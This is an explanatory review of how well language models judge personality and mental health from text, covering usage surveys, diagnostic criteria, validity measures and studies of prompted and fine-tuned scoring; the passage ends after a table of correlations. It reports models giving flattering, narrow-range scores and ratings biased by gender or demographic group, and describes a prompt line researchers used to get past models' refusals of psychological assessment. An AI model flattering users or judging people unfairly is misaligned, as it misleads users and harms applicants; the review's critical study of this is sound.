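# Language models as judges of personality and mental health: how valid their verdicts are

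## What people ask chatbots to judge, and what makes a psychological assessment valid

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Many people now use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to find out what kind of person they are, how they are doing, or whether they have a mental disorder. Researchers use the same models to score people for personality traits and symptoms based on their diaries, interviews and social media posts. Psychologists had standards for such judgements long before chatbots existed, and most of those standards apply here with little change.

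Three requests to chatbots are typical. One person pastes in a few months of messages and asks, "what is my personality?" Another, who has slept badly and cried a lot, asks, "am I depressed?" A third has watched several videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and writes, "I think I have ADHD, do you agree?"

Personality is a matter of degree and changes slowly, so the question about personality needs trait scores, which place a person on scales of how they tend to think, feel and behave over years. "Am I depressed?" is most plainly a question about a current state, and the true answer may be different next month. Depression is also a disorder, though, and a user may not know which they mean. The ADHD question needs a category as its answer, because a person either meets the criteria or doesn't. The user who asked it has also told the model which answer they expect.

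### How many people ask

The figures depend heavily on who was surveyed and what they were asked. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had turned to AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among people aged 18 to 29 and 30% among the uninsured. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support.

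Some surveys give much higher numbers. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health concerns at least once in a typical week. KFF's figure for people aged 30 to 49 is 18% over a whole year. A weekly share should be smaller than a yearly one, so the sample probably explains much of the gap. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against treating their result as nationally representative.

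Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a figure of nearly a third for the medical news site Healio. It comes from *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which covers 584 adults who already used generative AI, surveyed in Israel according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew-language science magazine *Hayadan*. Of these users, 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Both percentages are shares of AI users, not of the whole population.

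The link with distress is probably more informative than the headline number because it appears in quite different samples. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, respondents who screened positive for depression or anxiety were more likely to use AI for support. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey of 2,020 of its students. A quarter had used AI for support in the previous six months, some of them to understand their own mental health, and the share was over a third among students with very low wellbeing.

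Estimates vary even more for younger people, so a prevalence figure is nearly useless without its sample and the question asked. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 school students in England used chatbots for this purpose. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users.

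Few surveys separate asking a chatbot for a verdict from asking it for support or advice. KFF comes fairly close, finding that 11% of US adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026) lists making diagnoses among the reasons Americans have for using health chatbots. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* gives the share as one in four, from Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, but that figure covers physical as well as mental symptoms. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that more than 52% of consumers have used AI to self-diagnose a mental health condition. That figure is very unlikely to describe the general public, since it is over three times the share of KFF's respondents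 who had used AI for their mental health in any way in the past year.

In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 39% of psychologists had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. The association invited more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists in April 2026 and got 1,242 respondents, a completion rate of 6.3%. Psychologists whose patients had used chatbots may have been more likely to reply. The 39% is also a share of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one self-diagnosing patient in a caseload of fifty counts towards it.

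British surveys provide similar but less precise evidence. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support. That rise is hard to interpret without the starting level. *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), is more directly relevant. Of therapists who work with under-18s, 38% had clients who sought mental health guidance from AI, and some therapists described tools that encouraged children to self-diagnose ADHD or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

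In the KFF poll, 42% of adults who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a mental health professional afterwards. The rest did not, so the quality of the chatbot's answer matters a good deal for them.

### Trait scores and personality types

The standard scientific model of personality is the Big Five. It grew out of the idea that if a difference between people matters in daily life, ordinary language will have words for it. Psychologists gathered trait adjectives from dictionaries, had large numbers of people rate themselves and others on them, and looked at which words went together. People who come out as talkative also tend to come out as sociable and assertive, for instance. Five broad clusters kept turning up:

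- Openness: curiosity, imagination, a taste for new ideas and for art.
- Conscientiousness: order, self-discipline, reliability.
- Extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy in company.
- Agreeableness: kindness, trust, willingness to cooperate.
- Neuroticism: a readiness to feel anxious, sad, angry or ashamed.

Each trait is measured on a continuous scale, and a psychologist normally interprets a person's score by comparing it with other people's. Most people score near the middle, just as most people are close to average height, and no point on the scale separates introverts from extraverts.

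Many users ask by name for a different scheme, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. Katharine Briggs and Isabel Briggs Myers developed it from the psychiatrist Carl Jung's theory of types. It sorts people by four either/or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Combining one letter from each pair gives sixteen types, such as INFJ or ESTP.

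Psychologists mainly object to sorting people into types. Scores on each of the four scales cluster in the middle instead of forming two humps, so the dividing line falls where the most people score. Two people one point apart can get opposite letters, while one of them shares a letter with someone at the far end of the scale. The same person can also get a different letter on a retest. If each letter had an 85% chance of coming out the same a month later, independently of the others, all four would match only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

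The Myers-Briggs scales carry some information, since each correlates with one of the Big Five traits: extraversion–introversion with extraversion, sensing–intuition with openness, thinking–feeling with agreeableness, and judging–perceiving with conscientiousness. But none corresponds to neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to depression and anxiety, which is a problem if the person asking is in distress. Even if a chatbot reads a text well, reporting the result as a four-letter type discards much of the information it extracted.

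### What a diagnosis requires

Clinicians diagnose mental disorders using written criteria. In the United States, these come mostly from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Many other countries use the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*. For most disorders, a person must have enough symptoms for long enough, the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment, and no other explanation can fit better.

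A diagnosis of major depression under the current DSM requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks. One of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other symptoms include changes in sleep or appetite, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. The symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or another important part of life. The clinician must also consider whether a drug or a medical condition, such as an underactive thyroid, could be the cause. Finally, the clinician must ask about past episodes of mania, because a history of mania points to bipolar disorder, which calls for different treatment.

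History matters even more for ADHD. An adult must have at least five of nine symptoms of inattention, or five of nine symptoms of hyperactivity and impulsivity, for at least six months. Several symptoms must have been present before age twelve. They must appear in at least two settings, such as home and work, interfere with the person's life, and not be better explained by another disorder. Many people lose things, drift off in meetings and put off paperwork often enough to meet the symptom count in a bad month. Anxiety or poor sleep can produce much the same symptoms.

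Users can easily describe their symptoms in a message to a chatbot, but they tend to mention childhood history, symptoms in a second setting and possible medical causes only when asked. Interpreting what they write also requires context. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I felt stressed". The sentence may point to impairment if a minor hassle led to overwhelming stress, but it describes ordinary life if the writer had an important job interview coming up and coped.

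A short screening questionnaire doesn't make a diagnosis either. Ueda and colleagues used the PHQ-4, four questions about how often the person has felt anxious or low in the past two weeks. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 12, and the usual cut-off for moderate to severe symptoms is 6. In their sample, 34% scored 6 or more. Such a score is a reason to look further. Nobody has yet asked those respondents about impairment, other causes or earlier episodes, and some of them would turn out to have no disorder. *Pseudo-diagnosis* is a useful word for a statement that reads like a diagnosis but was made without the questions, history and exclusions a real one requires.

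### How to tell whether an assessment works

*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the same person or text is scored again. If a chatbot rates the same diary 70 out of 100 for extraversion on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, neither score is much use. But reliability is not enough, because a program that gave everyone a 70 would be perfectly consistent without measuring extraversion at all.

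*Convergent validity* is how strongly a score correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Suppose 200 people write a page about their week and fill in a standard depression questionnaire, and a model scores each page for depression. If the model's scores are valid, the people it rates highest should mostly be those with the highest questionnaire scores. Researchers express this as a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

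*Discriminant validity* is the degree to which a score differs from measures of other things. An "anxiety" score that tracks a depression questionnaire just as closely as it tracks an anxiety questionnaire is probably measuring general distress. Poor discriminant validity is common, including among conventional measures. Ringwald and colleagues compared people's daily self-reports with a questionnaire the same people had filled in at the start of the study, and several of the strong correlations were between scales for different problems.

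Categories such as diagnoses need other measures. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people have ADHD, and a chatbot suggests ADHD to 45 of those 50 and to 95 of the 950 who do not have it. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it detects, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its suggested diagnoses that are correct, is 45 out of 140, or 32%. A developer may well advertise the sensitivity, but a user who has just received the suggestion needs the positive predictive value, which depends on the *base rate*, or how common the condition is among the people who ask.

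### Why no yardstick is perfect

All of these measures except reliability compare a verdict with other evidence, which has its own faults. For this evidence, psychologists mostly rely on self-report, the judgement of people who know the person, and structured interviews.

Self-report means a person's own answers to a validated questionnaire. Only that person knows how much they worry at night, or whether they still enjoy the things they used to. But people can lack insight into how they come across, and some want to look better or worse than they are. A questionnaire also misses anything its designers didn't think to ask about.

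Informants are friends, partners, relatives or others who know the person well. They notice rudeness, lateness and withdrawal, including behaviour the person would never think to report, but they miss most of what the person keeps private. They see the person only in the settings they share, so a colleague and a husband may describe the same person rather differently and both be right.

In a structured interview, a clinician asks fixed questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. This is the strongest standard in common use for a diagnosis because the interviewer can ask for an example, judge whether the problem is severe enough to count, and check for anything that would rule the diagnosis out. These interviews take a lot of time and training, so large studies often use questionnaires instead. The interviewer also still depends largely on what the person chooses to tell them.

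The study by Ringwald and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. Its 108 participants, community members aged 18 to 40, had a clinical interview and then filled in an 81-item questionnaire every day for two or three weeks. The researchers scored five kinds of problem. On two of them, antagonism (hostile, callous or manipulative behaviour) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and constraint), the daily self-reports and the interview ratings correlated at less than .12, or hardly at all. This may be partly because an interviewer asks about long-standing patterns, while a daily questionnaire covers 24 hours. A model whose antagonism scores agreed perfectly with the questionnaires would have appeared to fail if judged against the interviews.

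It is fairer to compare a model's agreement with self-reports to the agreement other people achieve than to expect a perfect match. Ringwald and colleagues cite pooled estimates from earlier research that put the correlation between self-reports and informants' reports of psychopathology (mental health symptoms and maladaptive traits) at about .43 to .45. Agreement at that level is loose. If you split people into a higher and a lower half on each measure, a correlation of .44 puts about 65 in 100 in the same half both times, compared with 50 by chance.

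This is the benchmark for any claim that a model "agrees with" people's own account of their symptoms. It covers only agreement, not truth. A model that reaches .44 matches people's view of themselves about as well as an informant does, but both could be wrong about the same person. The benchmark also doesn't apply to yes-or-no diagnoses, and small studies estimate agreement imprecisely. With 108 participants, a true correlation of .43 will usually come out between about .26 and .57, so a model that scores .35 in one study and another that scores .50 in a different study may be equally good.

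## How a model turns text into a personality score

The simplest way to get a personality score from a language model is to give it some text and ask for a number. Take this invented diary entry:

> We had a team dinner on Friday. I'd been dreading it all week and nearly cancelled, but Priya saved me a seat and I was still there when they stacked the chairs. I got home and rewrote my to-do list, because the old one was a mess and I knew I wouldn't sleep.

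A researcher might put an instruction before a diary entry, such as "Rate the writer's extraversion from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Reply with one whole number and nothing else." If the model replies with a 3, the score is 3. Researchers call this *zero-shot scoring* because they give the model no example entries with correct scores. A user who pastes in their messages and asks "what is my personality?" is doing much the same thing, except that they usually let the model choose the traits and scale, and they get several paragraphs back.

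### One scoring run, step by step

The amount of text varies widely. The interviews scored in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 2,955 words, whereas half the Reddit posts used in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) had 25 words or fewer. In the diary entry, which has about fifty words, dreading the dinner suggests low extraversion, but staying until closing time suggests the opposite. The entry contains almost no evidence about openness, but a model told to score openness will nearly always give a number.

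The instruction names the trait and may also define it. It can come before or after the text, and can cover one trait or all five at once. It also sets the scale, which might run from 1 to 5 or allow only "present" and "absent".

A language model's score depends partly on chance, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities for the diary entry are 55% for a 3, 40% for a 4 and 5% for a 2. Repeated runs will then give different scores. A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, so the diary entry gets a 3 every time. The scores are then perfectly consistent, but they don't show that a 4 had a 40% probability. Averaging many runs drawn from the original probabilities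 would give about 3.35, which reflects the chance of other scores.

In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (2024), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 155 Czech adults and teenagers fill in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and write four letters each: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, scored each of the 620 letters separately, without being told which letters shared an author. It scored one trait at a time, five times each. The researchers threw out the replies that weren't a single number (fewer than one in a thousand), averaged the rest and rounded to the nearest whole number.

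Averaging makes scores more stable, and a standard result in psychometrics, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the size of the gain. If two single runs correlate at *r*, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .50, averaging five runs gives a reliability of 2.5 / 3, or about .83. But averaging only reduces error that changes from run to run. If a model takes every mention of a party as a sign of extraversion, it will do so in all five runs, and the average will contain the same error.

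Averaging scores from different models may remove some errors that only one of them makes. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had several models infer traits from social media activity at several times. After the researchers combined the scores over time, agreement between the models was .58 for neuroticism and up to .83 for extraversion. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the models have learned from much the same text and have probably picked up many of the same stereotypes. Their scores agreed far less with people's own questionnaires.

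### Other procedures and what they need

Asking for the trait directly needs only a text and a prompt. A second method also needs a questionnaire with a scoring key. The model fills in the questionnaire on the writer's behalf, and the scorer combines the answers. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory, for example, has two items for each trait. For extraversion they are "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet", with answers from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The second item is reversed, meaning that agreement indicates lower extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 8. If the model gives our diarist a 4 and a 5, the score is (4 + (8 − 5)) / 2 = 3.5. An advantage of this method is that the model answers the same questions as the people it will be compared with. However, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues,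 2026) lists inconsistent handling of reversed items among the known limitations of language models.

Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, used this inventory with ChatGPT-4 to rate 226 public figures. The model's ratings closely matched the combined ratings of 600 people (*r* = .76 to .87). This task is rather different from reading a diary, because much has been written about public figures and both the model and the raters could draw on their reputations.

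With *chain-of-thought prompting*, the model writes out reasoning before it gives a score. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to consider emotional tone and linguistic markers first. For the diary entry, the model might note the dread, the late finish and the rewritten list, and weigh them before giving a score. This method takes a longer prompt and more computing, but still needs no examples. A variant called PsyCoT combines it with the questionnaire method. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model takes one item at a time, works out what the answer implies about the trait, and updates its assessment.

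The remaining two methods need people whose scores are already known. In *regression on embeddings*, a language model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple statistical model then learns how to weight those numbers to predict the trait:

predicted score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

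where the *x*s are the numbers in the embedding and the *b*s are the weights. There are often more weights than people, so an ordinary regression could fit the training data perfectly and be useless for anyone new. Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression, which limits this by penalising large weights. It chooses the *b*s to minimise the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and a larger λ makes for more cautious predictions. The language model itself doesn't change.

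*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. The researcher gives the model texts with the correct scores, and training adjusts its internal numbers to bring its answers closer to those scores. Zhu and colleagues had interviews and questionnaire scores from 518 people. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of them and kept the other 20% for testing, so that they could check whether the model had learned about personality or only memorised the participants.

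Adjusting every number in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so for two open models the same team used low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original tables of numbers unchanged and learns a small correction to each, made by multiplying two thin tables together. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a correction of rank 8 requires learning about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

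Fine-tuning gave the best results in this comparison, and both kinds of prompting did poorly. Someone typing into an ordinary chatbot is using one of the prompting methods, so they can infer very little about the accuracy of its answer from a headline about a fine-tuned system.

### Which cues the scores rest on

Psychologists often use the *lens model*, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, to describe how people judge strangers. The judge can't see the trait and must rely on visible cues. In *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen*, Härtel, Schuler and Back set out two conditions for an accurate judgement. The material has to contain cues that are related to the trait, and the judge has to use those cues sensitively and consistently.

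Ordinary writing contains some information about the writer's personality. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had taken personality tests. For instance, people high in neuroticism used the phrase "sick of" and the word "depressed" more often than others did.

Whether a model uses such cues is harder to establish. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, studied this in BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older than the language models behind today's chatbots. They fine-tuned both models to classify writers as high or low on each Big Five trait, using 2,479 essays in which people had written down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The classifiers were right 59% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

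The researchers then used *integrated gradients* to find out which words influenced each decision. Roughly, this technique changes a blank input into the real text in small steps and tracks how much each word contributes to the change in the model's output. The contributions add up to the total change, so each word gets a positive or negative share of the decision.

Many of the influential words made sense. "Sorority", "weekend" and "football" counted towards extraversion, "homework" and "assignment" towards conscientiousness, and "hurt" and "wrong" towards neuroticism. A few looked odd, such as "hate", which counted towards agreeableness. *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports the researchers' explanation that the word appeared in sentences like "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me". That sentence shows consideration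 for the parents, which a program that only counted hostile words would have missed.

This is decent evidence that such classifiers pick up something related to personality, but I would not lean on it very hard.

The researchers examined only texts that the classifiers had sorted correctly, and they judged for themselves whether the words fitted the theory. The classifiers got about four decisions in ten wrong, so the cues that misled them matter too. The essays also came from students, which is why "college" and "class" ranked high for openness. Cues from student life, such as "sorority", are useless for judging older adults who are not students.

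### When the text names its author's type

Saeteros and colleagues ran the same analysis on Myers-Briggs types, and the results show how a classifier can appear to detect personality without doing so. Their second dataset contained 50 posts from each of about 8,600 people on Personality Café, an online forum for people interested in personality types. The posts were labelled with the type each person had given. Accuracy was 76% to 89% depending on the scale, much higher than for the Big Five.

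Part of that is an artefact of unequal group sizes. Most members of the forum called themselves intuitive types, so a program that labelled everyone intuitive would usually be right. A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of .50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

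The larger problem was that forum members often mentioned their own types. A post such as "as an INFJ, I need time alone" contains the label the classifier is supposed to predict, which machine learning researchers call *label leakage*. To measure it, Saeteros and colleagues replaced the type names with a blank symbol and trained the classifiers again. As a control, they also blanked out the same proportion of words at random.

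| Scale | AUC, original posts | AUC, type names blanked | AUC, random words blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion–extraversion | .739 | .596 | .729 |
| Intuition–sensing | .735 | .565 | .751 |
| Feeling–thinking | .816 | .744 | .814 |
| Judging–perceiving | .743 | .600 | .731 |

The type names made up 1.6% of the words. Removing them eliminated more than half of the advantage over chance on three of the four scales, while removing random words made almost no difference. Accuracy on the intuition–sensing scale still looked high at 86%, but the AUC was .565, barely better than chance.

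Even the lower figures may be too high. The blanked posts still contained jargon such as "7w6", a code from the Enneagram, another personality scheme, and "ni", short for introverted intuition in Jungian theory. The blank symbol itself was more common in extraverts' posts. Accuracy held up best for feeling–thinking, where the predictive words included "feel" and "love" for feeling and "logic" and "argument" for thinking. Those words could be real signs of a preference, or people could be describing themselves in the vocabulary of their type.

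A chatbot's training data certainly covers the sixteen Myers-Briggs types, even though the chatbot hasn't been fine-tuned on this forum. If a user pastes in messages that mention being an INFJ and the chatbot answers "INFJ", that isn't evidence that it inferred the type from their writing style. A fair test would remove such mentions first.

### How the prompt and the scale distort the score

Small changes to a prompt can change scores substantially. Derner and colleagues tried four versions, putting the task before or after the letter, with or without a definition of the trait. With the same letters and otherwise the same wording, the average openness score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.03 with the task first and 1.56 with the task last. Of 316 letters by people who rated themselves high in openness, the model rated 15 as high with the task first and 201 with the task last.

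The researchers also reported a *positivity bias*, a tendency towards flattering scores, which was clearest for extraversion. Depending on the prompt, the model gave low scores to between 0 and 13 of the 168 letters by people who rated themselves low on that trait. Job applicants' efforts to sound outgoing can't be the whole explanation, because one of two human raters who read the same letters rated 57 of them low.

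For other traits the bias is less clear. The model's average openness score was below people's own ratings under three of the four prompts, and its agreeableness scores were almost level with theirs. The model's scores repeatedly fell within a narrow range. For extraversion, their standard deviation was .44 to .70, compared with 1.03 for people's own scores. The model gave most writers similar scores, which were flattering for extraversion and agreeableness.

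When people's ratings fall in a narrow range, a model can look more accurate than it is. Derner and colleagues found that ChatGPT's scores were mostly closer to people's own ratings than the human raters' scores were. But a program that ignored the letters and gave everyone the group's average would have had a typical error equal to the standard deviation of people's own ratings. For extraversion, that error would have been 1.03, compared with 1.26 for ChatGPT's best result. The program would have beaten ChatGPT on the other four traits too. Small errors are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell people apart, and correlations are more useful. In this study, the correlations were mostly weak for both ChatGPT and the human raters.

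GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the exact figures are of historical interest. Di Cursi and colleagues found a related problem when they asked newer models, GPT-4 and four small open models, whether each Big Five trait was present or absent in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. The open models got either a short prompt or an enriched one that added a description of the trait, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives.

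With the short prompt, the model Phi-3 failed to give a usable answer for over 80% of the essays, and the enriched prompt eliminated this problem. But enriched prompts also made the models more likely to say that a trait was present, so they correctly identified more of the people who had it and wrongly included more of those who didn't. The printed template may partly explain this, because it gives adjectives for both "present" and "absent" but describes behaviours only for "present".

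The enriched prompt occasionally helped. Mistral, one of the open models, had labeled too few Facebook users agreeable, and the new prompt corrected this and produced the most balanced result in the study. But of the 135 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and trait that the researchers tested, only 13 reached an F1 score of .50 for both the "present" and "absent" groups. The F1 score is high only if a method finds most members of a group without including many people outside it.

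The yes-or-no scale is also a problem because most people are near the middle of a trait, so someone has to decide where "present" begins. GPT-4 was told to count "high or moderate" levels as present, but in the Reddit data only people with high scores had that label. GPT-4 could therefore correctly recognise a moderately open writer, follow its instructions, and still be marked wrong.

The short prompt for the open models also included the line "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person." Di Cursi and colleagues added it because many models refuse requests that look like psychological assessment. The workaround is sensible, but it has the models rate the text, while the researchers compared the answers with labels that describe the person. The two can differ, because a calm person having a bad day can write an anxious passage.

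### Copilot and 406 LinkedIn profiles

These problems appear together in a study of Microsoft Copilot, a tool that many offices already have. In *In the Blink of an AI* (2026), Härtel gave Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, the LinkedIn profiles of 406 people and asked it to rate their Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. Copilot rated every profile twice, and Härtel compared the ratings with the people's test scores.

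Correlations between the two rounds reached .81 for the traits that are easiest to see from outside and fell as low as .31 for less visible ones. At .81, about 80 in 100 profiles land in the same half of the ranking both times, and at .31 only about 60 do. An applicant's rating on a trait with such a low correlation would depend heavily on which round the recruiter saw.

Agreement with the test scores was weak even where the ratings were stable. The correlation was highest for intelligence, at .24, followed by openness and extraversion, both at .20. With a correlation of .20, the ratings would correctly place about 56 in 100 people in the upper or lower half on a trait. Härtel found no convincing agreement for the less visible traits.

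Averaging more runs would reduce only part of the error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise a reliability of .31 to about .69. It would barely improve the scores for extraversion or openness if those ratings are already fairly stable, because most of their remaining error would be the same in every run.

Härtel also coded 32 cues in the profiles to see what the ratings were based on. Copilot used some valid cues with some consistency, which probably explains why it did better than chance. It also applied cues to traits they had little to do with. Its ratings were too favourable, covered too narrow a range and failed to distinguish between traits, so a profile that made a good impression tended to get good ratings on all of them. Ratings also differed between demographic groups in ways that could put some applicants at a disadvantage. Härtel concluded that relying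 on such ratings in hiring could lead to invalid decisions, unfair treatment and legal trouble for the employer.

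## How closely personality scores agree with questionnaires

Copilot's ratings of LinkedIn profiles had a correlation of at most .24 with test scores. In other studies, the correlation between a model's score and the person's own questionnaire score ranges from slightly below zero to above .70. The studies used different models, texts and questionnaires, and some researchers first trained the model on other people's scores. The texts, questionnaires and training seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

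### Facebook updates in 2024

Later studies often compare their results with those of *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024). Peters and Matz randomly sampled 1,000 adults who had taken a 100-item Big Five questionnaire through a Facebook app and donated their status updates to research. Their average age was 24, and 63% were female. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each person's latest 200 updates (about 3,400 words) in batches of 20 and rated the five traits from 1 to 5. Peters and Matz averaged the ratings over batches and over three runs.

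The models' scores correlated with the questionnaires at .29 on average (.27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4). GPT-4 did best on openness (.33) and worst on conscientiousness (.26), but the differences between traits were not statistically significant. Repeated runs agreed at .73 or better, so random variation can't explain much of why the correlations with the questionnaires were low. More text helped only a little, and for most traits 20 updates gave much of the accuracy of 200.

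GPT's correlation of .29 was still notable in 2024 because it was similar to those of models trained specifically to predict personality, even though GPT had been given no examples.

Peters and Matz also compared the models with people's friends. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them, and the friends' answers correlated with the users' own at .30 on average. Peters and Matz concluded that ChatGPT was about as accurate as human observers. They may be right, but with 68 people the true correlation for friends could plausibly be anywhere from about .07 to .50, so the comparison can do little more than rule out a very large difference in accuracy.

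The size of the models' errors varied with the gender and age of the person who wrote the updates. On the questionnaires, women scored higher than men on neuroticism and slightly higher on agreeableness. GPT-4's scores showed no gender difference in neuroticism and a large one in agreeableness. It also rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, where the questionnaires showed no significant difference. Its errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and larger for women on extraversion. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. The older users were those above the median age of a sample mostly in their twenties, so the study provides little evidence about how either model would judge a sixty-year-old.

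The correlations, however, were about the same for men and women and for younger and older users. If a model rates every man half a point too low on agreeableness, its errors for men grow, but the correlation among men doesn't change, because the differences between their scores stay the same. The bias would still matter to an employer who compared a man's score with a woman's.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

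Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They used two samples and two kinds of recording, one of people saying whatever came to mind and the other a daily video diary. The samples totaled more than 160 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*.

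Ringwald and colleagues, who later scored symptoms in the same sample, explain that participants had about a minute per diary entry to describe the most significant event of their day, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Participants made an average of 15 entries of about 120 words each. That is about 1,800 words per person, half of what Peters and Matz had for each Facebook user.

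Seven commercial models read the transcripts without any training examples and answered personality questions as they thought the speaker would. Wright and colleagues compared the agreement with self-reports to three benchmarks from earlier research:

- how well people's ratings of themselves match ratings by others who know them
- how well trait questionnaires match reports that people give on their phones in the course of daily life
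- how well purpose-built machine learning models predict questionnaire scores

The models' agreement with the questionnaires matched or exceeded these benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues call this agreement moderate, their term for correlations between .3 and .5.

Some models did better than others, but the average of their scores agreed with self-reports more strongly than any single model's scores did. Someone who asks a single chatbot about their personality doesn't get the benefit of averaging.

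The scores also predicted things other than questionnaire answers, including people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. This is useful evidence because agreement with questionnaires alone could just reflect people describing themselves the same way in both places. But some of these results may not be predictions in a strong sense, because the text may already describe the outcome. For example, a diary entry about a row with a sister already contains a good deal of information about how stressful that day was.

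The study didn't test the models against participants' friends or family. The university's announcement acknowledges this, but it also suggests that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do. The human benchmark came from earlier studies of other people, who may have differed from these participants in ways that affect agreement. For instance, Ringwald and colleagues report that recruitment for the diary sample balanced people with and without a history of mental health treatment. That probably produced a wider spread of neuroticism than a random sample would have, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The study also didn't test whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race.

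### The same task with 518 interviews

Zhu and colleagues published their comparison of prompting and training seven months later, in October 2026, and the prompted model did far worse. Their participants answered three to five questions aloud, for up to three minutes each. The first question was about the previous day, and the rest were about stressful events, coping or good experiences. The researchers compared the models' scores with results from the BFI-10, a Big Five questionnaire with only two items per trait.

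The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the questionnaire scores. The second column shows the standard deviation of people's own scores on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Trait | Spread of people's scores | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Regression on embeddings (largest model) | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | −.03 | .06 | −.09 | −.14 |
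| Conscientiousness | 1.30 | .16 | .57 | .69 | .72 |
| Extraversion | 1.09 | −.09 | .25 | .39 | .17 |
| Agreeableness | 1.13 | .07 | .53 | .63 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | 1.23 | −.03 | .25 | .42 | .40 |

Prompting produced scores that barely agreed with the questionnaires, and telling GPT-5 mini to reason first made little difference. Its average error for conscientiousness and agreeableness was more than 1.4 points on a 1-to-5 scale, larger than the error from giving everyone the group's average score.

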